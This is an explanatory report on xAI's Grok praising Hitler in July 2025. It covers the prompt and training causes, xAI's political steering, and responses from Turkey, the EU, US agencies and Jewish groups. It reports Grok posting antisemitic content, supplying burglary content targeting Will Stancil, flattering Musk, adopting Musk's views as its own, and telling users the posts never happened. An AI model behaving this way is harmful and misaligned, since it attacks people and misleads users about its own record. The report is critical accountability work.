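If the private Grok app had praised Hitler, this would probably have come to light, because users were clearly having abusive conversations there and showing them to others. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of chatbot conversations that users had made public, classed 11% to 13% of those with Grok as toxic, depending on the method of detection. This was generally the highest rate of any service in the study, while Perplexity, an AI search engine, had the lowest, at roughly 3% to 4%. Grok's rate may be higher because of which conversations people chose to share, or because its users are ruder or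 more fond of its "unhinged" style.

The app's behavior is therefore good evidence against the simplest version of the fine-tuning theory, in which xAI changed Grok's weights everywhere and this made it produce Nazi content. It isn't evidence against the theory that @grok ran on a special model. It also doesn't rule out a weakness shared by the app and @grok that only the old instructions brought out, which is roughly what we would expect if xAI and its critics were both partly right.

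The restored instructions probably triggered the posts on 8 July. They explain the timing, the change of style and the difference between the public bot and the app better than any other proposed cause. The weekend's replies probably had a different cause, most likely the published prompt and its looser treatment of sources. How much Grok's training made such posts more likely is much less certain.

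### Records that would settle it

xAI's deployment logs would be the most useful record. They should give the exact version of the model and of the surrounding software that @grok was using at each moment from the beginning of July. One look at them would confirm or refute the soft launch, and would show whether the app shared @grok's weights. They should also give the hour at which the "politically incorrect" line first went into use, as opposed to the hour at which somebody copied it to GitHub.

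The decisive evidence for individual posts is the full text that the model received. Seeing it for the first answer about Hollywood, the remark about Steinberg's surname and the reply naming Hitler would help a lot. Tone mirroring would explain the Steinberg remark if the text contained other people's jokes about Jewish surnames. If it contained none, the idea must have come from the model, and xAI's description of the mechanism would be wrong for the most famous example.

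The history of the old code would show who wrote the eleven instructions, when @grok had last used them, and with which model. If they ran in public for weeks without incident, they can't be the whole explanation.

xAI would also have to release its ablation results, including any runs on an earlier model and any that combined the restored lines with the prompt of 6 July. The company says that it normally tests @grok's prompt and tools against "the distribution of personas on X", meaning the range of people who use the platform. So it may already have the right collection of hostile test threads, and could run them again on the old weights if it has kept them.

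## Was xAI steering Grok to the political right?

Musk says xAI was steering Grok towards neutrality. In April 2023, when the company was a month old, he accused OpenAI's programmers of "training the AI to lie" and promised "a maximum truth-seeking AI", even if it offended people. Grok soon disappointed many of the people it was meant to please. According to a Washington Post article in the Press Herald, conservatives began complaining that December, two weeks after paying subscribers got the bot, that it endorsed diversity programmes and denied that vaccines cause autism. Musk told one of them that the internet, which supplied Grok's training text, was "overrun with woke nonsense", and the same month he promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

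Musk was still complaining about Grok eighteen months later. On 17 June 2025 a user asked @grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", though left-wing violence was rising. In a reply reproduced in Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025), Musk called this a "major fail" and "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and added that he was "working on it".

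Another user asked whether Grok agreed with Musk. Grok replied that it did not fully agree, and cited 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths, against 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths. Such counts depend on how one defines political violence, and a chatbot's figures need checking. But NPR reports that Grok's original statement has been true since at least 2001, which makes it a poor example of bias for Musk to have picked.

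### The case for correcting Grok

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each, in the winter of 2023–24. His paper *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports that most of the chatbots came out left of centre on nearly every test, though one, the Nolan Test, rated most of them centrist. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes an earlier remark by Rozado that Grok's political answers "tend to often be left of center".

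People who want to correct a chatbot's political slant argue that a bot millions of people consult should not favour one side, and that leaving a slant in place is also a political choice. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Wanting to correct a chatbot's politics, even through its prompt, is therefore not unreasonable in itself.

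Musk's claim that the internet causes the leftward slant is less well supported than the complaint that the slant exists. If the claim were right, the raw models that companies start from should lean left as well. Rozado tested five and did not find this, but their answers were so incoherent that the result is inconclusive. The slant may instead come from the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which the company controls.

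It is also unclear how much correction Grok still needed in July 2025. Rozado, in *New results of state of the art LLMs*, found Grok 3 closer to the centre than its rivals, which were still on the left. Platformer reported that Musk had shared research with similar findings by May.

Rozado acknowledges that these tests have problems. They make a chatbot choose from a fixed list of answers, and people rarely use chatbots like that. The tests also have calibration biases, Rozado writes in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*. Somebody has to decide where the centre is, a difficulty the US government also faced in July 2025, when it made "politically neutral" AI a condition of federal funding. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) objects that the criteria for political bias and truthfulness are inherently contestable.

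### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 the New York Times published a test of how xAI's edits had changed Grok's politics. Its reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the API, which lets programmers use the model directly. They put one of xAI's old system prompts before each question, which The Decoder describes as recreating Grok's older behaviour. They analysed thousands of answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

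With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say which side had been more violent since 2016, because it could not do so "without neutral statistics".

xAI published its next big edit at 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, a report by the news site The Verge. Besides the "politically incorrect" line and the line about media bias, the edit told Grok to look for sources "representing all parties" and not to mention its instructions unless asked. With this prompt, Grok told the Times that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Musk had got the answer he wanted, and it was less accurate than the one he had complained about.

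On 8 July, during the scandal, xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line. It kept the instruction to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, eWeek reports. Grok's answers then moved significantly to the left, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. This version answered "potentially infinite" when asked how many genders there are.

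The 11 July prompt told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". After this change, Grok called the idea of infinite genders "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there are two.

The Decoder says xAI went back on 15 July to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Reports differ on when xAI added and removed this permission. The Decoder reported at the time of the apology that the prompt published with it already contained a stricter version of the permission. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says xAI removed the permission in mid-July, but MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* says it was still there.

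Part of the confusion probably comes from xAI's use of separate prompts for separate products. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok 4's prompt at launch included the permission that xAI had just removed from Grok 3's. MediaPost is therefore right, at least about Grok 4. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias in language models, prints a Grok 4 prompt containing a sentence about Grok's identity that xAI added on 15 July, according to Willison. The same prompt still has the "politically incorrect" line in its original wording, without the later demand for empirical evidence.

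The Times found that the updates up to 11 July had together moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes.

That split is less lopsided than the headlines suggested. "More than half" of 41 questions means at least 21 moved right, and a third means about 14 moved left. If each of those 35 questions had been equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would have moved right about one time in six. So the count is weak evidence of a general push to the right. The pattern by subject and the abrupt changes after particular edits are stronger evidence that the prompts affected Grok's answers.

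### What old prompts can and can't show

Rerunning old prompts is a good way to isolate the effect of instructions, because if the model and the questions stay the same, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the prompt. The change from 6 July to 8 July is the most informative, because Grok's answers moved left after xAI deleted the line permitting it to be politically incorrect. This would almost be a test of that line alone, but xAI made several other updates between the two dates.

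The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and The Decoder compares them to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that much of the slant in the public product came from those instructions. But Rozado's tests would place a model similar to ChatGPT left of centre. The public Grok could therefore be to the right of its underlying model without being to the right of the average voter.

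The method can't recreate @grok as it was on 8 July. A survey question sent through the API comes without a hostile thread or search results, and Willison found that the published prompts leave out at least one of the instructions xAI blamed. The method also can't detect any change xAI made to the model itself between May and July, because the reporters were adding old prompts to whatever model the API offered. A shift to the right or left doesn't show whether an answer became more accurate.

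### Why an instruction can overshoot

xAI presumably wanted different answers on subjects such as taxes, gender and political violence. The line it wrote named no subject. The permission therefore covered questions about Jews as well.

The instruction's phrase "politically incorrect" was also ambiguous. Conservative columnists and comedians use it to describe their views, but so do people who present racism as honesty. It is also the name of a board on the forum 4chan, usually shortened to /pol/, that is notorious for antisemitic posts. xAI has not said whether Grok's training text included that board. But a model trained on a wide range of internet text will have learned the phrase from both kinds of writing, and the instruction did not specify which kind to imitate.

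Even a limited shift in a bot's answers can greatly increase the number of extreme ones. Suppose the answers are spread from left to right in a bell curve, and only those more than three standard deviations (a measure of spread) to the right of the average are extremist, which is about one in 740. If an instruction moves the whole curve one standard deviation to the right, the share rises to about one in 44, or seventeen times as many, while nearly all the answers remain unobjectionable. Real answers may not follow a bell curve, and antisemitism isn't just an extreme form of conservatism. Still, a company that checks only the typical answer can easily miss an increase in rare, extremist ones.

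The condition that claims be "well substantiated" was meant to prevent this. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* asks what qualifies as well substantiated, and who decides. In practice Grok had to decide in seconds, under another instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. News organisations are among the most likely to have debunked a conspiracy theory, so this instruction weakened that safeguard.

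The instruction may also have made Grok more defiant without giving it a consistent political direction. That Saturday, Grok blamed cuts backed by Trump and Musk for deaths in the Texas floods, and added "Facts over feelings". On Tuesday it defended its antisemitic posts by saying "reality doesn't care about feelings". A few weeks later, *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by Promptfoo, a company that sells AI testing tools, rated Grok 4 to the right of most rivals but still left of centre. Grok 4 was also the model most likely to contradict the others and to take extreme positions, and it was the harshest on Musk's companies.

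Such steering doesn't inevitably overshoot, though. Grok 4 kept the original "politically incorrect" line in its prompt for the private app, apparently without a comparable outbreak of extremist output.

### Would careful training have worked better?

Fine-tuning would let a company be more precise. The training examples could include a conservative argument about taxes, a conservative argument about abortion and a flat rejection of a claim about Jewish control of the media. The model would then learn the difference from these examples instead of having to infer it from two words. The company could also test whether the new version's answers had changed on subjects it meant to leave alone. Rozado showed that fine-tuning can move models to chosen places on the political spectrum with only modest amounts of political text.

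Musk came to a similar conclusion after failing to solve the problem with the system prompt, and hoped the next foundation model would solve it. When Grok 4 turned out to consult Musk's posts before giving an opinion, xAI likewise wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

Fine-tuning has its own risks, including emergent misalignment, and is harder for outsiders to follow. Anyone could read the "politically incorrect" line in the prompt on GitHub within hours, but there is no comparable public record of the examples xAI trains on. A company that made its political corrections through fine-tuning instead of the prompt might get better behaviour but face much less scrutiny.

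Hall's study suggests it would be simpler to keep using the prompt but ask for neutrality. "Be neutral" instructs a model to represent both sides, whereas "Do not shy away from politically incorrect claims" instructs it to ignore one side's objections.

### Do left-leaning answers reflect the evidence?

The economist Paul Krugman thinks there was little to correct. In *The Road to MechaHitler*, he asked Google about climate change and tax cuts. Its AI summaries said that climate change is real and mainly caused by people, and that tax cuts rarely if ever pay for themselves. Krugman argues that these answers summarise expert opinion fairly well and look left-wing only because Republicans have taken positions that contradict it. On this view, the only way to move Grok to the right was to get it to accept conspiracy theories, many of which are antisemitic.

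The first half of this argument is persuasive for factual questions. Grok's answers about vaccines in 2023 and political violence in 2025 annoyed conservatives but were correct, so an instruction that changes such answers makes Grok less accurate.

But political tests also ask about values. Evidence can't settle whether abortion should be legal or how large a government should be, so a model that consistently gives left-wing answers to those questions has a slant. Krugman's claim that Grok could move right only through conspiracy theories is also too strong. In the Times' tests, Grok moved right on questions about government and the economy, and people can favour a smaller state without believing anything false. Krugman says he has no expertise in the technology. He is also a committed opponent of the Republican Party, which he calls fascist in the same essay.

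### Did xAI seek a shift to the right?

xAI was almost certainly steering Grok to the right. Musk repeatedly announced that aim, and the edits followed the complaints and echoed their wording. His description of the goal as neutrality doesn't conflict with this, because a bot that starts on the left has to move right to reach the centre.

But some changes are hard to explain as an attempt to move Grok to the political centre. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", according to New England Public Media (2025). Low birth rates are one of Musk's favourite concerns. The question is a matter of opinion, so the change did not correct a factual error.

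It is less clear how closely Musk directed the other edits. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 8 July that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes, and nothing in the public record shows who wrote the "politically incorrect" line.

Timoneda compared how Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 answered questions about abortion, on a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal). When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer agreed with liberals, and its average answers to them ranged from 3.9 to 4.7. Timoneda cautions that nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended this.

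Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, shows a different pattern. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a text classifier to compare its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. About nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative than Wikipedia's, compared with about half of the Democratic ones. But the size and direction of the difference depended on the politician's voting record in Congress, and the most liberal politicians' biographies read as more liberal than Wikipedia's. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money got no detectable extra help. The model may be writing about each politician as that politician's supporters would, which would be closer to mirroring than to favouritism. This interpretation is tentative, because the classifier can't distinguish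 endorsing a position from describing it.

### Did the shift contribute to the posts?

It probably did, though the evidence is weaker. The weekend's Hollywood replies fit the "politically incorrect" line well, but according to The Verge, Grok wrote them before xAI published the line, so the line can have influenced them only if @grok was already using it. xAI blamed Tuesday's posts on other instructions.

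One of those instructions told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". It had the same political purpose as the 6 July line but was blunter. So even if the July edit had no effect, xAI's own account implies that an earlier attempt to make Grok defy political correctness helped cause the posts. The company attributed the failure to old code and excessive engagement, and did not mention the instruction's political purpose.

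### Did anyone intend them?

There is no good evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. People who suspect this can point to The Verge's observation that Musk has responded favourably to antisemitic claims on X. But xAI deleted posts while Grok was still writing them, turned the bot off the same day and apologised that week. The posts embarrassed the company just as it was launching Grok 4. They also didn't help the political aim, since they gave Musk's critics a much better example of bias than anything Musk had found in ChatGPT.

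There is much better evidence that xAI was careless than that it was steering Grok to the right. In May, an unauthorised change to the prompt on one political topic led Grok to bring up South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Less than eight weeks later, xAI told Grok, in a single sentence that named no subject, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

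## How did governments, customers and Jewish organisations respond?

Turkish authorities acted against Grok's posts within about a day. The European Commission took ten weeks to send X written questions about them and had reached no decision by early December 2026. The US government announced new business with xAI within a week of the posts.

### Turkey's order against about 50 posts

After Grok's obscene replies to Turkish users, the Ankara chief prosecutor opened an investigation into three criminal offences, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches probe into AI chatbot Grok over hateful content*. The offences are insulting the president, insulting the memory of Atatürk and publicly denigrating religious values. Such insults carry up to four years in prison, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025).

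The prosecutor also asked a court to block the posts under a different law, Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, which allows restrictions on content to protect national security and public order. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* (2025) reports that a court approved the request early on Wednesday 9 July. xAI had switched off @grok's text replies at 1:13 that morning, Turkish time, so the bot had probably stopped writing before the court ruled.

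Some early reports made the order sound much broader than it was. bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* reported a nationwide ban on the chatbot, but the transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said that day that Turkey had not imposed a total ban, though it would if necessary. According to Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, the authorities had identified about 50 posts. A later bianet report, *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, describes how X deleted some of them and hid others from users in Turkey. People in Turkey could still use Grok on 14 July, when Global Voices published *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025).

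In September 2025 a Turkish court went further and ordered a block on the whole @grok account, again under Article 8/A. X had still not enforced the order in August 2026, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*. The order would have stopped people in Turkey from tagging @grok in a thread, but not from using the chatbot built into X. The reports give no end date for the blocks on individual posts.

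None of the reports mentions charges against anyone, and it is hard to see whom a prosecutor could have charged, since a chatbot can't stand trial, the users who asked for insults didn't write them, and xAI didn't choose the words. Uraloğlu came close to describing this problem when he told reporters that AI is software that acts within limits set by its makers, and that it was "unacceptable for it to insult people upon request".

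Reuters and Global Voices described the July order as Turkey's first against an AI tool. However, Stockholm Center for Freedom, which monitors rights in Turkey, cites a count by the monitoring platform Expression Interrupted that includes four Grok posts blocked in February 2025. That would make the July order the second. The February date is odd because users could not tag @grok until March. The count also totals only 12 posts, so it must leave out the 50 from July.

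Turkey's quick response is little indication of how serious the posts were, because Turkish authorities block a lot of online content. They blocked more than 311,000 websites in 2024, according to figures from Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association reported in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security*. The 12 Grok posts in the other count concerned allegations about officials and public institutions, such as favouritism in hiring, stock market manipulation and fake diplomas, rather than obscene insults. Courts blocked those on grounds of national security and public order too. Faruk Çayır, a lawyer, warned that trying to stop AI systems from answering questions on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship.

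### Poland's complaint

Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said on the radio on 9 July that the government would report Grok to the European Commission: "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence." The same day he wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, and asked for an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

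heise online's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok* quotes the letter's description of "erratic replies full of swear words", many of which Gawkowski thought could be called defamatory. He made a stronger charge as well. According to Stieffatre, in *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*, Gawkowski wrote that there was good reason to believe the harm had arisen not "by accident, but by design", and cited the "politically incorrect" line.

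Gawkowski wrote three days before xAI blamed a different set of instructions. But his complaint does not depend on intent, because the Act is about whether a platform foresaw its risks and dealt with them.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of X

The Act puts extra duties on very large online platforms, which are those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of them. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its services, including the spread of illegal content and threats to fundamental rights. X must also send the Commission a separate assessment before it launches a feature that would seriously change its risks.

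Virkkunen (2026), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, told the European Parliament that national law and, exceptionally, EU laws other than the Digital Services Act determine which content is illegal. A post praising Hitler can therefore be a crime in Germany and lawful elsewhere in the Union. The Commission can ask whether X had considered that a bot with its own account might post such things, and what X had done to prevent it, without having to prove that each of Grok's replies was unlawful.

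X does not seem to have assessed Grok's risks, at least not in the reports the law requires. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok or assessed it as a potential risk. Vergnolle concluded from the corporate and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. X might argue that Grok belongs to another company. This is one scholar's reading, and the Commission has yet to rule on it, though it took much the same position from the start. On 10 July, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that X had to assess the risks it poses, "including Grok" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments*).

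A platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. Kroet reports that the Commission might also count the revenue of Musk's other companies if it held him personally liable.

### What the Commission did about the July posts

The Commission called in representatives of xAI for a "technical meeting" on Tuesday 15 July (Kolodny, *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*). Sandro Gozi, an Italian politician who sits in the European Parliament, had urged it to open a formal inquiry (Swindle, 2025, *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*). The Commission did not do so then, and it seems to have published nothing about what xAI said at the meeting.

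On 19 September, the European Commission sent X a request for information about Grok, with questions about "the antisemitic content generated by @grok in mid-2025". This is the clearest official step anyone in the EU took over the July posts. The Commission mentioned it in one sentence near the end of a press release four months later, which IT-Online, a South African news site, reproduces. X replied. By early 2026 the Commission was still evaluating the answer, according to VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026*.

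The Commission had several other disputes with X at the time, separate from its response to Grok's posts. It was already investigating the platform in July 2025, in a case it had opened in December 2023, long before X users could tag @grok. That case led to a €120 million fine in December 2025, the first under the Act, for deceptive blue checkmarks, poor transparency about advertising and failure to give researchers access to data, but not for Grok's posts. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court and that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the challenge.

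Regnier, speaking for the Commission, called Grok's output "appalling" in November 2025 in response to posts newer than those from July. *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (Foo, 2025) mentions the July episode only as background.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok, after users had got it to produce sexualised images of women and children. The short announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), gives those images as an example of the illegal content at issue and does not mention antisemitism. The investigation could still matter for the July posts, because the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of putting Grok on the platform and whether it submitted the separate assessment before launching Grok's features. If X did neither,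 it had already failed in that duty when @grok praised Hitler.

On 3 December 2026, seventeen months after Gawkowski's letter, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open, so the Commission had neither found X at fault over the July posts nor cleared it. Poland could not easily have moved faster by itself, because once the Commission opens formal proceedings under the Act, national regulators lose their power to pursue the same suspected breaches.

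Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to enforce the Act less. That pressure may have made the Commission more cautious, but no public evidence shows that it delayed the questions about July.

### The plan to offer Grok to US agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, made the only decision that the posts may have changed. Its leaders were keen on Grok. The Independent, citing a Wired investigation, quotes an employee who said that staff kept asking the leaders whether they were sure and were told, "No, we gotta have Grok".

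xAI could sell through GSA in two ways. It could join the Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide list of approved suppliers, or it could form a special partnership, in which GSA negotiates one low price for all agencies and publicly announces the deal. xAI announced on 14 July that it was on the list, and the partnership was also close to being announced.

GSA's leaders were still interested in Grok at first. Futurism, also citing Wired, reports an employee's account that they asked "Where are we on Grok?" the week after the posts. The employee's reaction was, "Do you not read a newspaper?" But shortly before the planned announcement, staff were told to remove Grok from the offering.

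GSA gave no clear official reason for the delays. Two employees told Wired they believed the MechaHitler episode was the cause. They were well placed to hear about such things, and the sequence of events fits, but the decision was somebody else's. FedScoop, which covers government technology, wrote of "reported delays in the wake of company controversies", but it may have been relying on Wired's report, the best-known account of those delays.

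The decision did not last. Wired reported at the end of August that the White House wanted Grok made available again, and on 25 September GSA announced the agreement. Each agency could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027. xAI also promised to provide engineers to help agencies use the models. GSA (2025) described the 18-month term as the longest of any AI agreement in its programme up to then.

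If the employees were right, the posts delayed xAI by some weeks and perhaps embarrassed it. The company can't have lost much direct revenue, since it was charging only 42 cents. At that price, xAI is presumably hoping that agencies will come to depend on the product and pay more later, and a short delay does little damage to that plan.

### The Pentagon contract and military use

On Monday 14 July, less than a week after @grok praised Hitler and two days after the apology, xAI announced a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the company launched a new division for government customers at the same time.

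The department most likely settled on xAI before 8 July and saw no reason to change its mind. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received AI contracts too, as Kolodny notes, and the department could hardly have chosen four suppliers and agreed terms with them in six days. The contract's date is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the department was rewarding xAI or was indifferent to the posts. Officials did, however, have time to postpone xAI's announcement if they had wanted to.

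The department has not published any assessment of whether the July posts affected its plans. xAI said the fault lay in software that served only the public account on X, and a military customer would be using Grok through a different product with different instructions. An official who accepted that explanation could reasonably have gone ahead. But the evidence for it came from xAI, and what the episode had shown about the company's testing applied to every customer.

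Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January 2026 speech that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's own networks. The following month, Axios reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. The department expanded Grok's role from a development contract to everyday use despite any internal doubts raised by the July posts.

### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress objected in a letter to Musk on 21 July, asking about testing, warning signs and the promises xAI had made in May. xAI did not have to answer. A congressional committee can subpoena a company, compelling it to produce documents or send witnesses, but individual members can't, however many of them sign a letter.

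Neither Musk nor xAI seems to have published an answer to the letter. xAI may have replied privately, as companies often do, although a company with good records could have benefited from answering the questions about safety testing in public.

In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth rather than to xAI about the company's Pentagon contract. She asked how xAI had come to receive it and raised Grok's record of offensive and inaccurate output. The Pentagon was arguably the better recipient, since it could have attached conditions to its money, such as independent tests before each update. It has not announced any such conditions for xAI, and its public response in the following months was to adopt Grok more widely.

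### Jewish organisations

On 8 July, while @grok was still posting, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, wrote on X that Grok's output was "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic, plain and simple". It said the posts would encourage the antisemitism already growing on the platform. Foo reports that the deletions followed complaints from X users and the ADL. xAI says it had noticed the replies itself that morning, so it is not known whether the complaints sped up the deletions.

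In January 2025 the ADL had defended Musk over a raised-arm gesture at an inauguration event, calling it awkward, though many people took it for a Nazi salute. That makes its condemnation in July harder to attribute to habitual hostility towards him.

It also said that companies building language models should employ experts on extremist rhetoric and coded language. A specialist would have recognised the phrase "every damn time" in Grok's posts at once, whereas a filter that looks for slurs would have missed it. The Blue Square Alliance offered reporters the same kind of expertise.

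xAI did not take up the suggestion in its apology, and didn't say that anyone who understood antisemitic language would be running its new checks.

Neither organisation seems to have replied publicly to the apology itself, although they could have criticised the thread for not mentioning Jews. Timing may be one reason, because xAI posted it late on a Friday, after the Sabbath had begun in much of the United States, and by Monday the news was about the Pentagon. The lack of a reply does not show that they accepted the apology.

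### Linda Yaccarino's resignation

Yaccarino, who had run X for two years, resigned on 9 July, the day after Grok praised Hitler. Many people connected the two events. In her statement she thanked Musk but gave no reason for leaving.

Yaccarino's departure seems not to have been a simple response to Grok's posts. The New York Times reported that she had discussed leaving with X employees before the posts appeared. If so, the posts can't have prompted her decision, although they may have made it easier to carry out or affected when she announced it. She also would not have been the obvious person to hold responsible, because she ran X and its dealings with advertisers, while xAI's engineers built Grok and wrote its instructions.

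xAI has not said that anyone lost a job over the July update.

### Did anyone sue?

Nobody whom Grok attacked on 8 July appears to have sued xAI or X over the posts by December 2026. Will Stancil came closest. While users were still asking Grok how to break into his house, he wrote on X that he would gladly work with any lawyer who wanted to sue and find out why Grok was publishing such things. A lawsuit might have answered many open questions, because an American court can order a company to hand over internal records.

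Most of the targets had weak legal claims. American courts don't generally let members of a very large group sue for defamation over insults to the whole group, so a Jewish reader could not have sued over Grok's claims about Jews. Stancil's position was stronger because Grok had named him, but defamation requires a false statement of fact, and burglary instructions and violent fantasies don't obviously qualify. He would have needed another claim, such as negligence. The woman in the TikTok screenshot may have had the best defamation case, because Grok had wrongly accused her of celebrating children's deaths. But NPR did not name her, and she may not have wanted the attention a lawsuit would bring.

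X and xAI could also have tried a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects American platforms from most liability for what other people post on them. It is unsettled whether the law covers text written by a platform's own chatbot. There are good reasons to think it does not, because the company supplied the words itself, though a company could still argue that users had asked for them.

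The politicians Grok insulted relied on public authorities instead of suing privately. Turkish prosecutors acted over the remarks about Erdoğan, and Gawkowski reported the insults against Tusk to Brussels along with the antisemitism. Both routes were cheaper for them than suing a company owned by the richest man in the world.

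## Did the fixes hold?

On 15 July 2025, three days after its apology, xAI said it had dealt with two more problems, both in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 answered with the "MechaHitler" meme it had found on the web. When they asked "What do you think?", it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and answered in line with it.

*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4 consistently replied "Hitler" when asked for its surname and nothing else. This is compatible with xAI's account, since a model looking for a surname might well drop the first part of "MechaHitler".

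The 12 July fixes couldn't have prevented either problem. xAI had removed old instructions from the software behind @grok, but these answers came from a different product and didn't depend on a hostile thread.

### How a failure became a search result

After 8 July, the internet was full of screenshots, jokes and headlines that put "Grok" and "MechaHitler" side by side. When a user asked Grok 4 a question that neither its training nor its instructions answered, it searched, as it would for any other gap in its knowledge. Many of the pages it could find accurately reported what @grok had written, but Grok 4 mistook them for information about its own name. It would probably have adopted a harmless nickname just as readily.

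People who posted the answer online then created more pages connecting the two names, which gave the next search even more apparent support.

xAI broke this loop at the search. It told Grok 4 that on questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and that it should avoid searching in these cases. Willison records that xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because a user could otherwise have got round the instruction by telling Grok to look.

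The fix has a drawback because it covers Grok's behaviour as well as its name. The reliable accounts of Grok praising Hitler are all on third-party pages, which Grok is now instructed to distrust and not to look for. If someone asks whether it ever did so, Grok would have to answer from its training text, which for Grok 4 may well end before 8 July. @grok had already been telling users that the posts never happened, and this instruction makes it harder for a model to correct that.

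The instruction also doesn't affect training. Articles about MechaHitler are now on the public internet, where xAI gets most of its training text, so later models can learn to associate Grok with MechaHitler without searching. This isn't necessarily harmful, since a model can know what an earlier version wrote without imitating it.

### Asking Grok what it thinks

When Willison asked Grok 4 to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position in its reasoning. Its system prompt did not instruct it to consult Musk. The Decoder reports similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and free speech, but not for an uncontroversial question about the best type of mango.

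Willison's explanation is that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so it used Musk's views as a guide to its own. The question's wording greatly affected the answer. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it gave a longer answer with a range of sources and a table of arguments for each side.

xAI's remedy was another line in the prompt, which told Grok not to base its answers on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Two days earlier it had promised to fix the model itself, so the line looks like a stopgap.

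In November 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4.1, @grok began to flatter Musk, telling users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and could beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", much as he had blamed manipulation in July. The Verge looked at Grok's published prompt and found the line about Musk's beliefs, but nothing that would explain the flattery. So either the line failed to override a tendency in the model, or the cause was in text that xAI had not published.

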